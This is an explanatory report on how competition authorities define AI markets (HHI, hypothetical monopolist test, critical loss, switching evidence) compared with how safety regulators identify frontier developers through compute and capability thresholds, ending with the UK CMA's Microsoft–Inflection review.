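# Antitrust Market Definitions and Safety Definitions of Frontier AI

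## What competition authorities and safety regulators each count

Competition law (called antitrust law in the United States) and AI safety rules both apply to companies that build large AI models. Competition authorities look for firms with power over a market, while safety regulators look for models that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, or that could escape their developers' control. Both must first decide which companies to examine, and their methods differ so much that, in the same industry, competition authorities can count dozens of competing developers while safety regulators count a handful of frontier developers. A frontier developer is one that a safety rule singles out because of its models' compute or capability, or its own size; the exact meaning depends on the rule.

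In its 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, but only 8 that offered the best performance at a given price. The brief describes the market as "highly oligopolistic" and its leadership as highly contested. A safety regulator would draw up a different list from those 8, because a cheap model with modest capabilities can be on the OECD's price-performance frontier if nobody sells a better one at the same price.

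### Foundation models and how they reach customers

The product in question is the foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many uses. In *Antitrust and AI*, a speech she gave as a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, Holyoak (2025) describes foundation models as programs that learn to predict patterns from vast amounts of information. Once trained, the same model may write text, make images, analyse financial data or predict the structure of a protein. The developer then has a very large file of numbers, the model's parameters or "weights", and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

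*AI Foundation Models* (2023), a review by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes most of the ways developers get a model to customers. The most visible is direct subscription, in which people pay monthly for a chatbot or coding assistant that the developer runs, or use a free version. Businesses more often buy access through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model on the developer's servers, and they pay by the amount of text processed. A cloud company can also resell API access to one developer's model alongside models from that developer's rivals.

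Some developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, sometimes subject to licence conditions. The CMA notes that Meta let most businesses use its Llama 2 model without charge but required a further licence for services with more than 700 million monthly users. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit, lists businesses that adapt such models to a particular field, tune them to different hardware, host them and sell API access, or build them into finished applications. The original developer may earn nothing from these businesses.

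A developer can also keep a model to itself. The CMA reported that Bloomberg built BloombergGPT into its own financial software and did not license it to others. A strictly internal model is one that its developer uses, perhaps for research or to write code, but has not released to customers in any form.

These routes show up differently in sales figures. Subscriptions count as the developer's revenue, while resold access counts at least partly as the cloud company's. Free downloads are recorded only if someone counts them, and internal models have no sales to record.

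### What a competition authority wants to know

A competition authority asks whether a firm has market power, or would gain it through a merger or an agreement. A firm with market power can profitably keep its prices above the competitive level, or let quality, variety or innovation fall below it, because customers lack good enough alternatives. Authorities also worry about exclusion, where a firm keeps rivals away from customers or from inputs they need. Size alone is not an offence, and Holyoak stresses that a firm that pulls ahead by making better or cheaper products has done what the law is meant to encourage. The inquiry also doesn't cover everything that might go wrong with AI. The CMA left safety to other regulators and to government, while acknowledging that competition alone would not secure good outcomes.

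To judge a firm's market power, officials usually first define the relevant market, which is the set of products and the area within which they measure that power. The European Commission's *Notice on the definition of the relevant market* (2024) defines the product market as all the products that customers regard as interchangeable, given their characteristics, prices and intended use. It defines the geographic market as the area where conditions of competition are similar enough to assess together. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "market". A company may truthfully say that it competes in a global AI market and mean only that it sells everywhere.

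The market boundary for foundation models is unclear. Holyoak asks whether they compete with search engines, with photo-editing programs like Photoshop, or even with doctors and lawyers. If customers treat image-generating models and photo-editing software as substitutes, both belong in one relevant market, and the developer of an image model has a smaller share of it than it would have of a market for image models alone. The amount of computing used to build the model affects this analysis only insofar as it makes the model better or cheaper in customers' eyes.

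A firm's market share is its portion of total sales, or occasionally of another measure, within that boundary. The European Commission usually counts sales to outsiders and leaves out supplies within a corporate group. Where sales are misleading, it can use other measures, such as active users or downloads for products with no price, or research spending in industries that invest heavily in new products. An open-weight developer with no revenue can therefore still have a market share. In principle, so can a developer that has not sold anything yet, though the Commission would have to choose to depart from its usual method.

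Authorities then often combine the shares into one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. If $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$ are the percentage shares of the $n$ firms in the market, then

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2.$$

The index approaches zero when there are many small firms and reaches 10,000 when one firm has everything. Take an invented market in which firm A has 40 percent of sales, B has 25, C has 15, and D and E have 10 each:

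$$40^2 + 25^2 + 15^2 + 10^2 + 10^2 = 1{,}600 + 625 + 225 + 100 + 100 = 2{,}650.$$

Squaring gives big firms extra weight, so A alone contributes 1,600 of the 2,650 points. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.8 for this market of five sellers.

The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* classifies a market between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The invented market is well above 1,800. If D and E merged, the index would rise by twice the product of their shares, $2 \times 10 \times 10 = 200$ points. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the US agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, sets a presumption against any merger that adds more than 100 points and leaves the market above 1,800. The companies may rebut that presumption.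 The guidelines still shape merger review, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a guide for practising lawyers.

All of these calculations require reliable market shares, but the OECD's economists found data on AI market shares difficult to obtain. When shares are hard to measure, the US guidelines allow the agencies to count the significant competitors instead.

### What a safety regulator wants to know

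A safety regulator wants to know who could build or release something dangerous. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), much of the risk could come from a small number of decisions inside a few companies, such as whether to start a large training run or release the finished model. The decision to start training comes before the model has any customers.

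Regulators would ideally measure the risk itself, meaning how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Nobody can yet do that reliably for AI, so they use stand-ins. The commonest is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The sum is simple in outline. Imagine 20,000 chips, each performing $5 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, running for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

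$$20{,}000 \times (5 \times 10^{14}) \times (8.64 \times 10^{6}) \approx 8.6 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}.$$

That hypothetical run would be slightly smaller than the largest real ones, which probably passed $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a safety rule applies, such as the $10^{25}$ operations in the European Union's AI Act. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) bases the reasoning for such thresholds on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably as developers put more compute into them. If compute tracks ability, and ability tracks the potential for harm, a large training run is a reason to look closer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that fairly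 authoritative methods exist for measuring compute, that developers can estimate it before they build the model, and that data centre operators may be able to check the figure. A regulator who relied on market share would have to wait for the product to go on sale.

The same report lists drawbacks of using compute. Models for different media, such as text and video, need very different amounts of compute, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount that a given ability requires. Compute also doesn't indicate how widely people will use a model, which affects how much harm it can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that a threshold set above the largest existing models catches only the next generation, while one set below them leaves a margin of safety but burdens developers whose models turn out to be harmless. As developers train larger models, a fixed threshold shifts from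 the first position towards the second. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that any fixed threshold will catch more models each year, at an accelerating rate, so a rule aimed at a handful of models may end up covering many more.

Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as a first filter and base the more important decisions on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, shown in tests, above which extra safeguards apply. For example, a company might test whether its model can substantially help someone acquire a biological weapon. If the model can, the company tightens security or restricts access before going ahead. Capability is a better indicator of the harm regulators care about than a count of operations, but it is still a rough one, because harm also depends on who gets hold of the model and how well society has prepared.

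Some safety rules also depend on the developer's size, which brings them closest to how antitrust authorities assess a company. *The California Report* cautions that general size thresholds could cover huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

### Three meanings of "concentration"

People who call the AI industry concentrated may mean that it has few sellers, that one seller is much larger than the rest, or that few organisations can build the most capable models, regardless of how many firms sell AI.

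The number of sellers can be a poor guide to the size of the largest one. A market of six equal firms has an HHI of 1,667, below the US threshold for high concentration. A market of 41 firms, where one has 60 percent of sales and the other forty have 1 percent each, has an HHI of $60^2 + 40 \times 1^2 = 3{,}640$. The second market has almost seven times as many sellers but is more than twice as concentrated by this index.

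A firm's ability to build large models is also separate from its sales. In the invented market with an HHI of 2,650, suppose that A and C are the only sellers that have trained models above a compute threshold. B, the second-largest seller, makes its money by hosting open-weight models that others trained, and D and E sell small specialised ones. A sixth firm, F, has one very large model, which it uses only internally. Because F has no sales, the HHI would not change even if F trained a model ten times larger. A competition authority going by sales would count A, B, C, D and E, while a safety regulator going by compute would start with A, C and F.

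Published figures for real AI companies differ even more than these invented ones. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gets three very different scores for foundation models by changing the formula's inputs. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) and *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) report two more figures.

| What the index is based on | HHI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Business relationships among 1,204 organisations working on AI models | about 360 | *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* |
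| Number of frontier models each developer released, 2025 | about 490 | Akimitsu |
| Use of each provider's models on one platform, OpenRouter, July 2026 | about 1,150 | Akimitsu |
| Market shares in language-model services, early 2026 | 2,086 | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* |
| Number of frontier models by the developer's home country, part of 2026 | about 5,539 | Akimitsu |

The lowest score reflects the choice of data as much as the industry. It is based on counts of business relationships rather than sales, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* itself warns that revenue shares would probably give a higher result. The highest score is based on counting all American developers as one seller and all Chinese developers as another. That may interest a government worried about foreign dependence, but customers can still make developers from the same country compete for their business. *Tiered Super-Moore's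 Law* labels the score of 2,086 "moderately concentrated" under an older set of American bands, but it is highly concentrated under the current ones.

None of these scores is calculated for a relevant market in the legal sense. Akimitsu draws boundaries by stage of the supply chain, without testing what customers would switch to, and cautions that OpenRouter is a single platform that doesn't capture all use. The scores are also a poor guide to who can build the most capable models. The figure of 490 is based on 164 models released in 2025, all weighted equally, so a developer that released ten of them counts ten times as much as one that released only the strongest.

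Safety specialists sometimes need commercial figures. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which scientists wrote to inform governments, describes market shares in general-purpose AI as highly concentrated and warns of single points of failure, where one flaw in a model can disrupt many banks or hospitals that rely on it at once. Their exposure depends on how many of them use the model, so a modest model in wide use could cause such a failure without coming near a compute threshold.

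## How a relevant market is defined

Officials define a relevant market mainly by demand-side substitution, which means customers switching to another product when price rises or quality falls. Almost every product has some substitutes, so officials need a rule for how much switching puts a substitute in the same market. The usual rule is the hypothetical monopolist test. Officials imagine that one company sells every product in a group and ask whether it could profitably raise price by a small but significant amount, usually 5 to 10 percent, and keep it there. If so many customers would leave that the increase would be unprofitable, the group is too small to be a market.

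### The test step by step

Defining a relevant market starts with one product, typically one that a merging company sells. For example, suppose the developer of a hypothetical AI model, A, sells 100 units of use at $10 each. Answering customers' requests costs the developer $4 a unit, so it earns $600. If it raises the price by 5 percent, to $10.50, and loses 12 percent of its sales, it earns $6.50 on each of the remaining 88 units, or $572 in total. The price increase is unprofitable, so A alone is not a relevant market.

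Officials then add the closest substitute. If most of A's departing customers go to model B, officials imagine one company owning both models and raising both prices, so that it keeps the customers who move from A to B. Suppose B has the same price, costs and sales as A. Together they earn a profit of $1,200 before the price rise. If the rise drives away 9 percent of their combined sales, profit falls to $1,183, so officials add a third such model, C. Customers now have fewer alternatives to the higher price, and only 6 percent of sales are lost. Profit rises from $1,800 to $1,833. Because the price rise is now profitable, officials stop adding models and define the relevant market as A, B and C.

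A fourth model, D, stays outside the market even if some of the lost customers went to it. A relevant market is therefore usually smaller than the set of products a customer might consider. US officials can also examine the same merger in a wider market that includes D, provided that market also passes the test.

Investigators seldom have the data to follow these steps literally. Under the European Commission's 2024 notice, officials may treat the test as a way of thinking and rely on past switching, customers' views or companies' internal documents. The US agencies' 2023 merger guidelines also allow officials to define a market using evidence of strong direct competition between the merging companies, or practical signs such as distinct customers and distinct prices. The UK's CMA, in its 2021 merger guidelines, treats market definition as an aid to the analysis and often leaves the exact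 boundary open. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, thinks AI will lead officials to rely less on exact market boundaries. He argues that where officials cannot measure shares across a whole market, defining the market, measuring shares and judging market power become one analysis of competition.

### Critical loss

The critical loss is the share of sales a hypothetical monopolist can lose before a given price rise stops being profitable. In the invented example, it lies between 6 and 9 percent.

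Let $P$ be the price and $X$ the price rise, as a fraction of $P$. Let $M$ be the margin, the fraction of the price left after paying the costs that vary with sales. Each unit earns $MP$ before the rise and $(M+X)P$ after it. If the monopolist loses a fraction $L$ of its sales, it breaks even when

$$(1-L)(M+X) = M, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L = \frac{X}{X+M}.$$

For a 5 percent price rise at a 60 percent margin, the critical loss is $0.05/0.65$, or 7.7 percent. At a 20 percent margin, it is $0.05/0.25$, or 20 percent. A seller with a higher margin loses more profit with each departing customer, so fewer departures are enough to make the price rise unprofitable.

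For an AI developer, the costs that vary with sales are mostly the chips and electricity used to answer requests. Training costs the same regardless of the number of customers, so it doesn't enter $M$, and a developer can have a high margin while losing money overall. Holyoak said in June 2025 that she knew of no firm making a profit from foundation models alone. Margins may also have been thin at times. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites observers who thought that the leading developers' prices barely covered their variable costs. At a margin of 5 percent, the critical loss for a 5 percent price rise is 50 percent, and almost any plausible group of models would pass the test.

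### The objection from high margins

Merging companies have often used critical loss to argue for broad markets. They argue that because their margins are high, losing even a few customers would make a price rise unprofitable, so the market must include the products those customers would switch to. The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro replied in a 2003 article, *Critical Loss: Let's Tell the Whole Story*, that a high margin is also evidence that few customers would leave, because a company whose customers leave easily would normally have cut its price already.

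Model A's developer has a 60 percent margin, yet it would lose 12 percent of its sales if it raised its price by 5 percent. If a 5 percent price cut raised sales by 12 percent, the developer would sell 112 units at a profit of $5.50 each and earn $616 instead of $600. A profit-maximising developer would already have made that cut, so either this developer is not maximising profit or the estimate of how many customers would leave is too high.

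In the standard theory, a company that sets its price to maximise its own profit has a margin of $M = 1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is its own-price elasticity, the percentage of sales it loses for each 1 percent rise in price. A 60 percent margin implies an elasticity of about 1.67, so a company that alone raised its price by 5 percent would lose about 8.3 percent of its sales. In general, the loss from a price rise of $X$ is about $X/M$.

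Some of those sales would go to other products in the candidate market, and the hypothetical monopolist would keep them. Economists measure this with diversion ratios. *Demand estimation without outside good shares* (2026) defines the ratio from product $k$ to product $j$ as

$$D_{jk} = -\frac{\partial s_j/\partial p_k}{\partial s_k/\partial p_k},$$

where $s_j$ is the probability that a customer chooses $j$ and $p_k$ is the price of $k$. If $k$ loses 100 customers after a small price rise and 30 of them choose $j$, the ratio is 0.3. Adding up the ratios from $k$ to every other product in the candidate market gives the aggregate diversion ratio, $D$.

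For a group of similar products, the monopolist's loss is then about $(1-D)X/M$. The price rise pays if this is smaller than the critical loss:

$$(1-D)\frac{X}{M} < \frac{X}{X+M} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad D > \frac{X}{X+M}.$$

A candidate group of products is a market if its aggregate diversion ratio is higher than the critical loss. At a 60 percent margin, this requires only that more than 7.7 percent of the customers leaving one product choose another in the group. High margins are therefore evidence for narrow markets, although they first seemed to be evidence for wide ones.

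The reply's weak point is its assumption that each company already charges its most profitable price. The link between margin and elasticity does not hold if a developer keeps prices low to win users, or if its customers accept today's price but would leave in large numbers at a slightly higher one.

### A market for "the most capable models"

Many people would start from the strongest models when describing competition in AI. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports prices for six leading models in July 2026. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word, and set separate prices for the text a customer sends and the text the model writes. The last column gives the cost of running one standard set of benchmark tests.

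| Model | Developer | Price per million tokens, in / out | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $10.00 / $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | $5.00 / $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $5.00 / $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Moonshot AI | $3.00 / $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Zhipu AI | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $2.00 / $6.00 | $640 |

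Suppose officials start with Claude Fable 5, then add GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. They imagine that one company owns all three models and raises their prices by 5 percent. At a 60 percent margin, the three form a market if the company would lose less than 7.7 percent of their sales. Lost sales include those from customers who would switch to Kimi K3, cheaper models or human workers, and from customers who would buy no substitute.

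The price gaps are already far bigger than 5 percent. The tests cost 57 percent less on Kimi K3 than on Fable 5, and customers who still choose Fable 5 have turned down that saving. Raising Fable 5's price by 5 percent, about $280 on this set of tests, would probably not move most of them. But the result depends on the minority who are close to indifferent, and their number can't be estimated from a list of prices.

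Evidence that customers move work to cheaper models over small price differences would support defining the market more broadly. Routing software makes such moves easy by sending each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites one such system that cut costs by 85 percent on one benchmark and 45 percent on another. Whole companies sometimes switch as well. Taboga mentions a report that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Weaker models are also good enough for much work. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that about nine-tenths of the tokens it tracked in December 2025 went to models scoring roughly 0.6 or less on a capability index whose leader scored above 0.7.

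Other facts would keep the market narrow. Some jobs may be too hard for all but the strongest models. Taboga also points out that banks, hospitals and public bodies often need audit trails, rules on where data is stored and a supplier they can hold liable, and downloaded weights come with none of these. Such a customer might reject Kimi K3 at any price, but that would be a reason to separate services with these guarantees from services without them, regardless of how capable the models are.

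Kimi K3 was close to the most capable models in July 2026, so a market boundary based on capability does not exclude open-weight models. These models fit awkwardly into the hypothetical monopolist test because the monopolist would have to control every company hosting the model, and customers with enough hardware could still run it themselves. Thomas therefore treats the difference between downloading a model and buying access to a running one as a separate issue in market definition. The supply of hosting can respond quickly. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosting companies in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025, and any of them with spare chips can add another open model. European officials can widen a market when suppliers can switch production that quickly and cheaply, while US officials count such rapid entrants as participants in the market they have already defined.

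Open models might also hold prices down without attracting many customers. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that they limit what closed developers can charge for a given quality even if no customers switch. Susan Athey, a former chief economist of the US Department of Justice's antitrust division, similarly said in 2024 that two or three open models of high enough quality could be enough to constrain the paid ones (quoted in Manne, Auer and colleagues, *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, 2024). For the hypothetical monopolist test, however, the limit has to be within 5 or 10 percent of today's price, because a monopolist could still raise prices by that much if the limit were far higher.

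### Where AI products strain the test

The price test doesn't work for free chatbots, because a 5 percent increase on a price of zero is still zero. Under the EU notice, officials can instead consider a small but significant and lasting fall in quality. The US guidelines similarly cover a worsening of any term that matters to customers, including features and innovative effort. For a chatbot, this could mean fewer messages a day or slower answers. A 5 percent decline in quality is hard to define, but the EU's General Court accepted in its 2022 *Google Android* judgment that the Commission need not fix an exact amount.

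Quality also complicates the test for paid products, because list prices don't reflect a model's speed or how many tokens it uses per task. Kimi K3 generated about 130 million tokens in the benchmark tests that Taboga describes, against a median of about 63 million, so its cost per finished task was higher than its price per token suggests. It was also less than half as fast as Fable 5. A developer could keep its price per token the same and still raise the real price of a task by 5 percent by making its model wordier.

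Rapidly falling prices make it hard to set the baseline against which a price increase is measured. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price of models as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years. A steady decline of that size is about 25 percent a month, so a 5 percent rise would undo less than a week of it. The decline comes mostly from new models, and individual closed models tend to keep their launch price. A monopolist could therefore exercise its power without raising a posted price, by releasing a better model later than it would under competition or by charging more for it. Officials would have to compare its prices with a forecast of competitive prices.

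Customers also use the same model for different jobs. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one API, Demirer and colleagues found customers paying an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation and $0.17 for translation. No model led in every use. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens from the same marketplace, likewise found no dominant model. A programmer would see no alternative to a strong model where a translator might switch to ordinary translation software. Manne and colleagues, who generally oppose early intervention in AI, argue that because of such substitutes, AI and non-AI products will often belong in the same relevant market.

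US officials can define a narrower market around particular customers if sellers can charge those customers more than others. Charging programmers more is difficult with a general API price, because a programmer and a translator pay the same rate for the same model, but easier with separate coding products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

A well-known error in judging substitution, the cellophane fallacy, comes from a 1956 US Supreme Court case. Du Pont made almost 75 percent of the cellophane sold in the United States. The Court found that buyers switched readily between cellophane and other flexible wrappings, so it put them all in one market, where cellophane had less than 20 percent of sales. Critics replied that a monopolist will raise its price until any further rise would drive away too many customers. Buyers are then already close to switching, so substitution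 looks high because of the monopoly price. The error matters most when officials are investigating a company's existing power. In a merger case, they mainly want to know whether the deal would weaken competition further, and the current price is often a reasonable starting point.

In AI the fallacy could make a market look too wide. When a customer like Lindy leaves an expensive closed model for a much cheaper open one, the switch may show that the two compete, or that the closed model's price is already high enough to drive customers away. Prices below the competitive level cause the opposite error and make a market look too narrow. Holyoak described developers in 2025 as being in an "open" phase, offering generous access that they might later restrict or charge more for. If prices are unusually low, few customers will leave over a 5 percent increase, so a small group of products can pass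 the test even though customers would have good alternatives at a normal price.

### Evidence on switching between models

The best data on what customers do comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where changing models takes little technical effort. Its customers are mainly app developers, and programming accounts for almost half of recent use. According to *AI Premium*, OpenRouter handles about 2 percent of the world's monthly token use. Demirer and colleagues combined OpenRouter's records with data on business customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

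They studied six model launches on OpenRouter in 2025, comparing each new model with the five most popular existing ones for 20 days before and after. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one-for-one, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Claude 4 Sonnet then drew customers from Claude 3.7 in the same way. Use of Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which one popular coding app offered free, grew quickly without an obvious drop for any rival. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier study that the joint paper supersedes, Fradkin found much the same for three of these launches. He also noticed that Claude 3.7 kept its customers at $3 per million input tokens, although Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored higher on a coding benchmark.

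These results are limited evidence for very narrow markets, perhaps a single developer's family of models, because no developer raised its prices. Customers have good reason to stay when they get a better Claude at the old price, and this reveals little about where they would go if all Claude models became more expensive. Total use was also growing so fast that a rival could lose customers to a new model without its own usage falling. The results do count against the inference Korinek and Vipra drew in 2024, when they treated the leading models as close substitutes because users rated their answers almost equally. Customers mostly stayed with the same developer despite those similar ratings.

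Evidence on price itself is scarcer, because closed developers seldom change their prices. Demirer and colleagues therefore compared companies hosting the same open model. Using 32,539 daily observations, they estimated an elasticity of −1.11, so a host that raised its price by 5 percent would lose about 5.6 percent of its usage. By the critical loss formula, that increase would be profitable at any margin below about 85 percent. A single host would then count as its own market even if 20 others sold the identical model, which is hard to believe. The estimate comes from day-to-day changes, and customers would have longer to react to a lasting increase. It also doesn't measure switching between models, which officials would need to define a market containing several models.

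*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper, estimates how use of one product changes when the price of another rises. Lisk grouped 53 models into 20 products by developer and tier, followed them for 27 weeks from August 2025, and used a statistical model in which customers could substitute more easily within the open-weight and proprietary groups than between them. When one product's price rose by 1 percent, use of another product in the same group rose by 0.126 percent on average, compared with 0.008 percent for a product in the other group. The effect within groups was about 15 times as large, with a range of roughly 10 to 49 times when the data were resampled. This is the most direct evidence for separate markets for open-weight and proprietary models. However, Lisk chose the two groups in advance, so the study cannot rule out a stronger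 division elsewhere, such as between coding and chat.

Lisk's estimate of how customers respond to a product's own price is less certain. The elasticity was −0.78, but −1.10 under a different assumption about total market size. At −0.78, a 5 percent price rise would lose only 3.9 percent of sales and be profitable at any margin, so one developer's flagship tier would be a market by itself. A company maximising its immediate profit would already have raised the price. Lisk suggests that developers may be charging less to attract users and build loyalty. If so, officials cannot infer from developers' margins how many customers would leave, which makes Katz and Shapiro's shortcut unreliable here.

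Later figures make the division between open and closed models look less fixed. Taboga reports that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of January 2026 and 23 percent in one week of July. Their use nearly tripled, from 4.6 trillion tokens a week to 13.2 trillion, while use of all other models grew about fifteenfold. Most new work went to those other models, so the fall in share doesn't necessarily mean that existing customers left. When use is growing this quickly, a developer that raises its price can lose future sales. If cheaper models win those sales because of their price, they belong in the same relevant market even if existing customers never switch.

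Using several models at once, which economists call multi-homing, could make switching easier. Fradkin found it in all four of the popular apps he examined, but this may reflect different users of the same app preferring different models. In the Azure data, which follows individual firms, more than 75 percent used a single model in mid-2023 and slightly more than half did by mid-2025, but most firms with several models still put over 90 percent of their use into one. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. In a survey cited in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, 11 percent of business teams had changed provider in a year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from an existing provider. A rarely used second model still matters for market definition, because a firm that has already connected it to its software can move work there if the first becomes too expensive.

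One cost of switching AI providers depends on whether the customer is in the middle of a task. Providers often keep a temporary copy (a cache) of text they have already processed, and charge much less when a customer sends that text again. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared staying with a DeepSeek service that had cached a customer's history with moving that history to a Qwen model that had not. The first request after the move cost 1,225 percent more for a history of 10,000 tokens and 2,529 percent more for 200,000. When neither provider had a cache, the Qwen model was 44 to 47 percent cheaper. A customer halfway through a long task would therefore not switch over a 5 percent price rise, but might well start the next task elsewhere.

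*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed consumers, recruited largely from online technology forums, about a 25 percent price rise. Of 69 paying ChatGPT users, 43.5 percent said they would keep their plan, 21.7 percent would downgrade, 20.3 percent would switch to a competitor and 14.5 percent would stop using AI tools. At a 60 percent margin, the critical loss for a rise that large is $0.25/0.85$, or 29.4 percent. The share who would switch or stop is higher, at 34.8 percent, so paid ChatGPT plans alone would be too narrow a market.

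If one company owned every paid chatbot, most of the people switching might move to another of its paid chatbots. If the company lost only those who would stop altogether, the loss would be 14.5 percent and paid chatbots would be a relevant market. If everyone who would downgrade moved to a free plan, the loss would be 36.2 percent and the market would have to include free chatbots too. Answers from 69 people to a hypothetical question cannot settle which figure is right, particularly as 82.4 percent of respondents already used at least two chatbots and may find switching easier than most people would.

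## The AI markets that competition authorities have examined

Officials have relied on web traffic, companies' internal documents, and answers from rivals and customers instead of running the hypothetical monopolist test on AI products. The UK's CMA has published some of the most detailed work of this kind. By late 2024 it had opened five cases about deals between large technology companies and AI developers, but it had reached a conclusion about competition in only one, the deal between Microsoft and the start-up Inflection AI.

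### Microsoft and Inflection

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost everyone at Inflection, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Inflection had its own foundation models and a consumer chatbot named Pi. Microsoft also paid for a licence to Inflection's technology and for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring. Because Inflection still existed and kept Pi, Microsoft argued that no business had changed hands and there was no merger to review.

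In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA concluded that a team that moves together, with its shared know-how, can count as a business in merger law even if the old company keeps the name and the website. The CMA reasoned that models and chatbots go out of date quickly unless the people who understand them keep working on them.

Officials then identified two products that both companies supplied: consumer chatbots and foundation models. They treated these as separate markets because most people who want a chatbot can't use a bare model instead. Someone would first have to tune the model for conversation, add safeguards and test the results. Officials also separated consumer chatbots from those built for a particular company's needs, and they received no evidence that older, rule-based chatbots belonged in the same market as AI ones. They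 considered both markets globally, since developers offer much the same products everywhere apart from a few countries, such as those under US embargo.

The CMA left open which of these market boundaries was correct because it found no competition concern "on any plausible basis". If a merger is harmless in both the narrowest sensible market and the wider ones, the choice between them doesn't affect the result. The decision treats foundation models as a relevant market only as a working assumption, and it isn't proof that they are one.

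The decision also does not support a separate market for the most capable models. Officials assessed all foundation models together, though they noted that some developers offer "frontier" models that advance the state of the art while others build models for narrower purposes.

### One set of web visits, used twice

Officials gauged each chatbot's size using figures from SimilarWeb, a company that estimates website traffic. Microsoft supplied the data and chose the 14 chatbots. The published figures are ranges, to protect commercial secrets.

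| Chatbot | Share of UK visits, February 2024 | Share of UK visits, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60–70% | 50–60% |
| Gemini (formerly Bard) | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Character.ai | 5–10% | 5–10% |
| Claude | 0–5% | 5–10% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| Pi | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| Eight others, each | 0–5% | 0–5% |

Pi ranked tenth, well behind the ninth-ranked chatbot. Its visits grew slightly between January and April, while many rivals' visits grew much faster.

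The CMA needed these figures to show that it could review the deal. At the time, UK law let it review a merger if the target's UK turnover was above £70 million, but Inflection's was not. The alternative was the share of supply test, which applies when the merging businesses together supply at least 25 percent of some type of goods or services in the UK and the merger adds to their share. The CMA may use any reasonable description of the goods or services and any suitable measure. The category need not be a relevant market, because the test only determines whether a deal is significant enough to examine.

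Microsoft objected that the visit data left out mobile apps and chatbots built into other software, such as its own Office programs, and that the 14 chatbots were an improvised selection. These are serious faults in a measure of market share, but they matter less when the test is only whether the share reaches 25 percent. ChatGPT, Copilot and Pi together received at least 60 percent of visits to the listed chatbots. Their true share could be below 25 percent only if total visits were more than $60/25 = 2.4$ times the listed ones, so unlisted chatbots would need more than 1.4 times as many visits as all 14 listed chatbots together. Officials thought it unlikely that the missing part of the market was large enough to change the result.

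Microsoft also objected that the staff it hired brought no share with them, since Pi and its users stayed with Inflection. The authority responded by using visits to Pi in the month before the deal to measure the business the team had been running. On that view, the deal added Pi's few percent to Microsoft's share, and any increase was enough.

Almost all of that combined share came from OpenAI's ChatGPT. The CMA counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's because Microsoft's 2019 investment had given Microsoft the ability to influence OpenAI's policy. Microsoft had left OpenAI out of its own estimates. Copilot and Pi together had at most 10 percent of visits, so the test would not have been met on this measure without OpenAI.

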